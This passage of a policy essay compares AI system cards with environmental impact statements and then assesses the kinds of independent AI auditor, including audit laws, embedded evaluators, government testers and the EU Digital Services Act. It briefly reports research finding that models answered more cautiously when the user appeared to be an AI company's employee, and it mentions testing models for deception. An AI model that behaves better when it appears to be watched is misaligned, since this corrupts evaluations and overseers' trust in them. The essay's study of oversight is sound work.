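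In 2010, Australia's federal government approved Melbourne's expansion onto rare native grassland as a single programme, instead of judging each housing development separately. In return, the state of Victoria promised 15,000 hectares of grassland reserves by 2020. The state's auditor-general found in 2020 that Victoria had acquired only about a tenth of the land. The assessment recognised the cumulative loss, which separate statements might have missed, but the protection depended on the state buying land over the ten years after approval.

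A programme assessment of hospital AI would be the natural place to count how many hospitals depend on one model, and each new system card could refer to it. But five years would be far too long to rely on such an assessment, because one on chatbots finished in December 2021 would predate ChatGPT.

### Where the Supreme Court drew the line

The Uinta Basin in Utah has a lot of oil but poor transport links, so producers truck the oil out over mountain passes. Seven counties proposed an 88-mile railway to connect the basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railway lines, held six public meetings, received more than 1,900 comments and published its final environmental impact statement in 2021. The statement covered wetlands, wildlife and air pollution along the line. It noted that the railway could lead to more drilling in the basin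 (upstream) and more refining on the Gulf Coast (downstream), but did not fully analyse either.

A federal appeals court found this inadequate and threw out both the statement and the approval. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025).

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, drew the boundary at the railway because NEPA's text refers to the "proposed action". He reasoned that wells and refineries are separate projects that other people would build, and that other agencies have power over them but the Board does not. In his view, the Board did not have to study the effects of drilling just because the drilling was foreseeable or might never happen without the railway. Courts should accept any reasonable and "manageable line" an agency draws. Kavanaugh was also worried about delay, because fear of lawsuits had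 led agencies to write ever longer statements, and work on this railway had not begun more than three years after the Board approved it.

The other three justices, led by Sonia Sotomayor, reached the same result on narrower grounds. Railways must carry any lawful cargo on reasonable request, so the Board could not have rejected the line because of what refineries would do with the oil. On this view, NEPA requires an agency to study an effect only if the agency could act on the findings, and an agency with more power to prevent harm has a greater duty to look for it.

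A system card that covers only the model resembles an environmental impact statement that covers only the railway. A developer could use most of Kavanaugh's argument to defend this limit. Other companies build the products, hospitals decide how to use them, and health ministries and competition authorities have powers the developer lacks. If the developer had to trace every consequence, it might never publish anything.

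The argument is narrower than it first appears, because Kavanaugh accepted that a project's own effects can count even when they occur far away or much later, such as run-off that kills fish many miles down a river. Emotional dependence on a developer's own chatbot seems similar to run-off, since no second project comes between the product and the harm. The developer also sets its own prices. Only cases like the hospitals' reliance on another firm's patient-record software are comparable to the refineries. Even after *Seven County*, an impact statement covers a wider range of effects than most system cards do.

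Sotomayor's reasoning is even harder for a developer to use, because a developer isn't obliged to serve everyone. Anthropic already makes organisations apply for access to Mythos, and any developer can write conditions into its contracts or cut off a customer. If the duty to study a harm grows with the power to prevent it, developers should study much of what their business customers do.

The boundary also determines who has to analyse an effect, and an effect outside it may still be large. The Board had estimated that oil production made possible by the railway could add between 0.04% and 0.1% to the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and the upper figure is about as much as Sweden emits. Several agencies regulate oil wells and refineries, but if a developer leaves dependence on AI out of its system card, there may be nobody else responsible for it.

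Critics of the decision fear that agencies will now split large projects into small ones to avoid scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) says that focusing on the project at hand could depart from the older practice of considering cumulative effects, but that this is not certain because agencies may still choose a wider scope.

### What comments and alternatives can add

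Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How Does Stakeholder Involvement Affect Environmental Impact Assessment?*, write that there is "scant evidence" of what impact assessment achieves, environmentally or otherwise. Since so many of its forecasts are also vague or wrong, the best case for copying the process rests on two features that don't need accurate forecasts.

Open comment brings in people who have information the author lacks. Eagle County in Colorado lies on the existing line that most of the oil trains would use after leaving the new railway. It argued that the Board had misjudged the effects on that line and on the nearby Colorado River, and the appeals court agreed that this part of the analysis contained serious errors and omissions. The railway's backers did not ask the Supreme Court to review that finding. In the earlier hospital example, a developer knew only that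 between 5% and 60% of hospitals used its model. The two software firms could have narrowed that range by each submitting a short comment.

The other is the duty to set out alternatives. A forecast can be wrong and still rank the options correctly. Suppose a statement predicts that one route will destroy 40 acres of wetland and another 60, and the true losses are twice as high, at 80 and 120. The first route is still better. A developer could likewise compare its chatbot with and without a more engaging voice, or an immediate public release with one limited to a few customers. If its detector missed half of the unhealthily attached users of each version, it would still identify the worse version, but it could rank them wrongly if it missed a larger share in one than in the other.

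Sponsors can abuse this duty too. The alternatives have to meet the project's "purpose and need", so a sponsor can define that purpose so narrowly that only its own plan makes sense. For example, a developer whose stated purpose was to give every user the most engaging assistant possible could easily dismiss a less engaging alternative.

American agencies are now giving the public fewer chances to comment. In July 2025, several departments issued procedures that made publishing a draft statement optional, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. People who can comment only before a draft exists can suggest what to study but can't point out mistakes in the draft. On 3 December 2026, President Trump signed a law designed to speed up approvals for renewable and fossil fuel projects, CBS News reports in *What to know about the bipartisan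 permitting reform law* (2026). While the Senate was considering the bill, Jones (2026) reported in *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* that critics were concerned shorter timelines and narrower access to the courts could reduce scrutiny of environmental harm.

Supporters of faster approvals make a serious point that also applies to AI. A developer that faced lawsuits over its forecasts would probably write longer system cards with vaguer predictions, which are harder to prove wrong. Requiring a few numerical forecasts, and protecting developers from liability for honest errors in them, would be more useful than another hundred pages.

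### A decision that is still open

Impact statements differ from system cards mainly in timing. An agency finishes an impact statement before it decides whether to approve the project. One member of the Surface Transportation Board voted against the Uinta railway because he thought the Board could refuse it over the harm from more drilling. He was outvoted, but the Board had a real choice, and anyone who commented was trying to influence that choice.

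By the time a system card comes out, the developer has usually decided to release the model. Nobody outside the company has to approve it, so commenters have no public decision to influence and opponents have no approval to challenge in court. The developer doesn't have to reply to comments either. Adding a comment period and a list of alternatives to today's cards would therefore copy the format of an environmental impact statement without giving people the same reason to read it.

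Developers could publish a draft card a few weeks before release and answer the main comments. Some would object that this warns rivals and delays useful products, and a company releasing a new model every six weeks would almost always have a comment period open. An annual statement on a whole product line would be more practical, though the company would still be assessing its own products.

The comparison with environmental impact statements works best when a public body has a decision to make. If a health ministry had to approve a model before hospitals could connect it to patient records, it could demand an impact statement from the developer and invite hospitals and software firms to comment. The ministry could also compare using one model everywhere with dividing the hospitals between two suppliers. If it kept records of which hospitals used which model, it could check the forecasts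 two years later, which environmental agencies have seldom done.

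## Which independent assessor could measure which risk

A health ministry is one of several outsiders that could measure what a system card leaves out. Five kinds of assessor already work on AI or have a role under recent laws. They differ in what they can see, who pays them, and what they can do when a company refuses to cooperate.

| Assessor | What it can see | Who pays | What it can do | How far it reaches |
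|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor that the developer engages | Models, records and staff that the developer or a law opens to it | Usually the developer, though METR has worked unpaid | Report, within its contract | One company |
| Licensed verification organisation | Much the same | Usually the developer | Report with official standing, which the state can withdraw | One company at a time, against common criteria |
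| Government tester, such as AISI or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models before release, mostly by agreement | Taxpayers | Test, publish and warn | Several developers' models |
| Researcher with a legal right to data | The records in an approved request | Universities and research funders | Publish, with a regulator to enforce the request | Several platforms and their users |
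| Public authority with compulsory powers | Contracts, prices and records from many firms | Taxpayers or a levy on industry | Demand evidence and often impose fines | A market or a whole sector |

The first two usually take money from the company they assess. Credit ratings show why that is risky, and an experiment in India tested a remedy.

### Honest auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the results of a different system that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tried with the regulator for two years.

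The researchers took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a new audit system. For those plants, they assigned auditors at random, so an auditor couldn't win customers by being lenient. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. Independent engineers back-checked a random sample of plants by repeating the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

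Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, while the back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Of every 100 plants, 93 had a clean report, and if the seven reported violations were real, 52 of those 93 were over the limit. The audits therefore gave the regulator almost no information, since a plant with a clean report had a 56% chance of being over the limit, compared with 59% for a plant picked at random.

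The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was really over the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the improvement. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs most. They had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator mainly punished extreme violations.

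The researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can separate their effects. Random assignment may also work less well for AI. Gujarat had many auditors and hundreds of plants. If only three organisations are competent to audit a frontier developer, each will expect to deal with the same few companies again and may hope for other work from them. Back-checks are more promising, because a second team can rerun a sample of an auditor's tests on the same version of a model, as long as the developer keeps that version available.

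Gujarat's auditors measured each plant's emissions but not the air people in Surat breathed, which also depended on traffic, wind and every other plant. To measure that air, a city needs its own monitoring stations. Similarly, better incentives would make an audit of one developer more truthful, but the audit still wouldn't cover other companies' customers.

### Audit laws in December 2026

Illinois has the only American law that will require independent audits of frontier developers. From January 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year. The developer will choose and pay the auditor. An earlier version of the law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, prohibits financial interests between the developer and the auditor, as well as fees that depend on the findings. It also lets the developer restrict auditors'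 note-taking and require them to read documents on the developer's premises.

A ban on fees that depend on the findings prevents only the crudest form of influence. Auditors in Gujarat had a reason to be lenient even without a bonus for each clean report, because the plant they audited would also choose the next year's auditor. The state's access to the results is also limited, since the developer sends it a redacted report and DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted one. The audit covers compliance with the company's framework for catastrophic risks, so a developer could pass every year without anyone examining its prices or its users' skills.

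StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's governor signed two acts on 9 September. The first (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. IVOs can charge the companies they assess market rates, but their fees can't depend on the result. Companies don't have to hire one. An audit to the recognised standard gives a company some help if it is sued over harm from its AI, because the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

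The second act covers auditors more generally. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell or conduct audits of the controls that AI companies need in order to comply with California law. Members of the public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final act mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

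These audits can cover more than catastrophes because California regulates other things too. Since January 2026, companies that offer companion chatbots have needed a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and an auditor could check whether it works. But no state law requires a developer to have controls on how many hospitals depend on its model, so these audits have nothing to check for that risk.

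Neither New York's RAISE Act nor California's SB 53 requires audits yet (Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026)). In late October, two New York legislators proposed a second RAISE Act, under which state-licensed examiners would evaluate developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years (StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026)). New York has also decided to do some testing itself, and its research centre will check companies' work instead of taking their word (Shanklin's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026)).

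Other governments are at earlier stages. Virginia is studying how to license auditors (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*), and a discussion draft in Congress would create federal licences. Australia's prime minister announced mandatory safeguards and a new regulator on 10 November (The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards*, 2026). The plan contains six duties (EconoTimes, *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*, 2026). Its requirements include third-party model evaluation, risk assessments and security controls (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). These evaluations would probably cover much the same risks as the American laws, since the government was responding to the Medicare breach.

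### The hiring audits that few employers published

New York City's law on hiring software shows that an audit requirement can achieve little if its scope is too narrow. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary.

The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. An employer can keep using the tool whatever the ratio is. The law also applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs does.

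Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers for a 2024 study and found 18 audit reports. The other employers may have used no such tool, decided that the law didn't cover theirs, or broken the law, and an outsider can't tell which. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city, which enforces the law, had looked at 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law's scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

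Frontier developers have similar discretion. In Illinois, the developer writes the framework and defines its thresholds. The auditor then checks whether the developer complied, and a vague framework is easier to comply with.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026, several AI companies promised to go further than any of these laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed having outside evaluators work inside AI developers, with access comparable to the company's own risk staff's and a right to publish. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge the same day.

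Timing is a good argument for this arrangement. External testers have often received a model shortly before its release, too late to catch a danger that arises during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face breach. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it tests models for deception and would get some of the new work, but the breach did involve a model that OpenAI never released.

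The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from evaluators and researchers, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no payment that depends on their findings, and no other significant business with the developer. It also calls for each company to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements, which would make it harder for a company to pick an assessor likely to report favourably.

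OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), even that access won't be enough if evaluators have too few resources or the company ignores them when making decisions. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California's governor asked a group of experts to advise in November on whether to require embedded evaluators.

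The most common worry is that evaluators will start to think like the staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk make friends at Friday drinks and then find it hard to criticise them. But he also says that auditors most need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. The contact with staff that makes an embedded evaluator useful therefore also threatens the evaluator's independence. Rotating evaluators between companies every year or so would help, but each new one would have to learn where to look.

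Critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned about AI catastrophes (Curi 2026, in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*). Such ties would presumably push an evaluator towards finding danger, while a developer's money would push it the other way. The ties could still narrow the range of risks studied, if evaluators who mainly fear a catastrophe study deception and bioweapons before lost skills or high prices.

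Doubts about methods are harder to resolve with better contracts. Huo's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026) reports many questions about the state of the science as well as the field's independence. An evaluator with full access still needs a test that measures the right thing, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls building such a test "notoriously difficult", and it is also hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings.

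Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company's employee. Embedding therefore raises a problem of its own, because an evaluator who works through a staff account might see slightly better behaviour than customers do.

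### Testers on the public payroll

Government testers don't take money from the developers they assess. AISI and CAISI can test several companies' models in the same way, and they can draw on secret knowledge about weapons that no private auditor should have. They also don't need a developer's permission to test a model it has released for download. CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025.

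Both institutes began with voluntary agreements for access to models that stay on the developer's computers, so a developer could offer less access after an embarrassing report. Governments also have their own interests, such as attracting AI companies and keeping up with rivals, and ministers can narrow a public tester's scope as easily as a client can narrow an auditor's. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

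From August 2026, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, require the developer to provide access, and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission therefore won't depend on the developer's goodwill, but it would still be testing a model.

A government tester can also study people. AISI's survey of emotional AI use in Britain needed no access to any developer's systems, and it covered every chatbot. Whether an institute does more such research depends on its budget and instructions.

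### Europe's rules for large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the nearest working system for measuring a product's effects on society. It mainly concerns social networks, marketplaces and search engines, and its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

Each of these companies must assess at least once a year how its service contributes to systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content, damage to elections and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. It must also do an assessment before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It then pays an independent auditor to check whether it has met its duties, and publishes reports on the assessments and the audit.

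The DSA also lets independent researchers see data that a company would rather keep private. A researcher applies to a national regulator and must show that the project concerns a systemic risk, that it is free of commercial interests, and that the data will be secure. If the regulator approves, the company must hand over the data, though it can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. Researchers have been able to apply for internal data only since October 2025, so this part of the law has had little time to produce results.

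The audits have been the least impressive part so far. Large accounting firms did most of the first ones, which companies published in late 2024. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, although these were the duties where readers had the most reason to doubt compliance.

The Commission has achieved more by using its own powers. In December 2025 it imposed the first fine under the Act, €120 million on X, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm from features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how much time children spent on the app at night. TikTok rejected the finding.

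The TikTok case is the closest precedent for dependence on a chatbot. The company had the usage figures and had to write an assessment, and an authority could compare the two. A similar duty could require chatbot makers to report figures like OpenAI's 0.15% every year, using a definition they couldn't change on their own.

The DSA applies to an AI assistant that is part of a service already subject to the strict rules. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, after users made sexualised images of real people with it. In 2024 the Commission demanded information from Microsoft about generative AI in Bing.

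A stand-alone chatbot is a harder case because the strict rules cover only online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT's search feature may qualify. OpenAI reported that it had about 120 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold. Early in 2026, the Commission was still considering whether to designate it. Even if it did, people could dispute whether the rules covered conversations without a search.

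The DSA's list of risks doesn't include market power, which the EU deals with through competition law and the Digital Markets Act. It also doesn't include a profession's loss of skill, though a researcher might be able to connect some cases to health or another listed risk.

### The case against wider audits

Companies object most often to the cost. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted a concern from the software industry's trade group, now known as BSA, that audits are expensive and the field is still developing. BSA later argued that a California framework for verification organisations was premature. Cost is a weak objection for the largest developers, because an audit at the lowest assurance level costs up to $600,000, or 0.12% of revenue for the smallest company that the Illinois law covers. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405*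 (2025) put the state's cost for an earlier version of the auditor scheme at $5 million to $10 million a year.

Qualified staff are scarcer than money. If 300 people could do this work and each audit occupied ten of them for three months, they could complete 120 audits a year if they did nothing else. That would be more than enough for the frontier developers but far too few for every hospital, bank and employer that uses AI. Wider audits would therefore either take experts away from the severe risks or rely on people who know much less.

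Capture can start before the first audit. An early draft of SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits over harm caused by models that a private body had certified. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of those certifiers. Lawmakers later replaced that protection with the weaker sentence about evidence in court. Having a reputation to protect did not stop the accounting firm Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. Supporters of auditing still answer concerns about capture by pointing to auditors' reputations, and the Transparency Coalition cites Andersen's collapse after it approved the accounts.

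Using more assessors also creates more places from which secrets can leak. If each had a 1% chance per year of a serious leak, the chance of at least one leak among five would be nearly 5% per year. Leaked model weights or details of an unfixed security flaw could cause the harm that the audit was meant to prevent. Users' conversations are also sensitive. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, data that an academic had collected through a Facebook quiz ended up with a political consultancy, and Facebook put the number of people affected at up to 87 million. Secure rooms reduce the danger but make it harder for anyone else to repeat the work.

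The most serious objection is that an audit can give false comfort, because this applies even when the auditor is honest and nothing leaks. A company that passes a narrow audit can call itself "independently audited", and few customers will read what the audit covered. In California it could also tell a jury about the audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. Auditors could limit the damage by stating on the first page which risks they did not examine. Companies' lawyers may resist, since the law firm Cooley warns its clients that frank reports can become evidence against them.

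These are good reasons not to have auditors assess every risk, but they apply much less to a health ministry asking hospitals which models they use. The ministry would need few AI experts and no access to model weights or private conversations.

### Matching the assessor to the risk

Each rating below applies only if the assessor is honest and competent and has the access and powers described at the start of the section. "Good" means the assessor could produce a useful measurement, "partial" means it could supply an important part of one, and "poor" means it would miss most of what matters.

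| Assessor | Market power | Emotional reliance | Loss of skill | Reliance of firms and sectors | Misuse that outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor that the developer engages | Poor: sees one company's contracts and none of its rivals' | Partial: can search the logs for signs, but not follow users' lives | Poor: logs show which tasks people hand over, not what they can do alone | Poor: sees direct customers, not the hospitals behind a software firm | Partial: can check the cases in the logs, but not victims' losses |
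| Licensed verification organisation | Poor: assesses one company at a time | Partial: could apply one definition to every chatbot, if its criteria include it | Poor: could verify a developer's trial, but not test a profession | Partial: could check backup plans if hospitals hired it too | Partial: could confirm that developers search their logs when victims ask |
| Government tester | Poor: can test for self-preference, but cannot see contracts | Partial: can compare chatbots and survey the public, but rarely sees logs | Partial: could run trials, but needs employers to take part | Partial: can find faults that several models share, but not count who uses them | Partial: can show what a model makes possible, not how often it happens |
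| Researcher with a legal right to data | Partial: can study steering and switching, but seldom gets contracts | Good: can link logs to surveys, with users' consent | Good: can test people with the AI switched off, if employers agree | Partial: can survey firms, which may refuse to answer | Partial: can count public images and posts, but not most private fraud |
| Public authority with compulsory powers | Good: can demand sales and contracts from every rival | Partial: can order companies to report, but needs researchers to find causes | Good: a health or education ministry can arrange regular unaided tests | Good: can require supplier registers and planned days without the model | Good: can match developers' logs with bank and police records |
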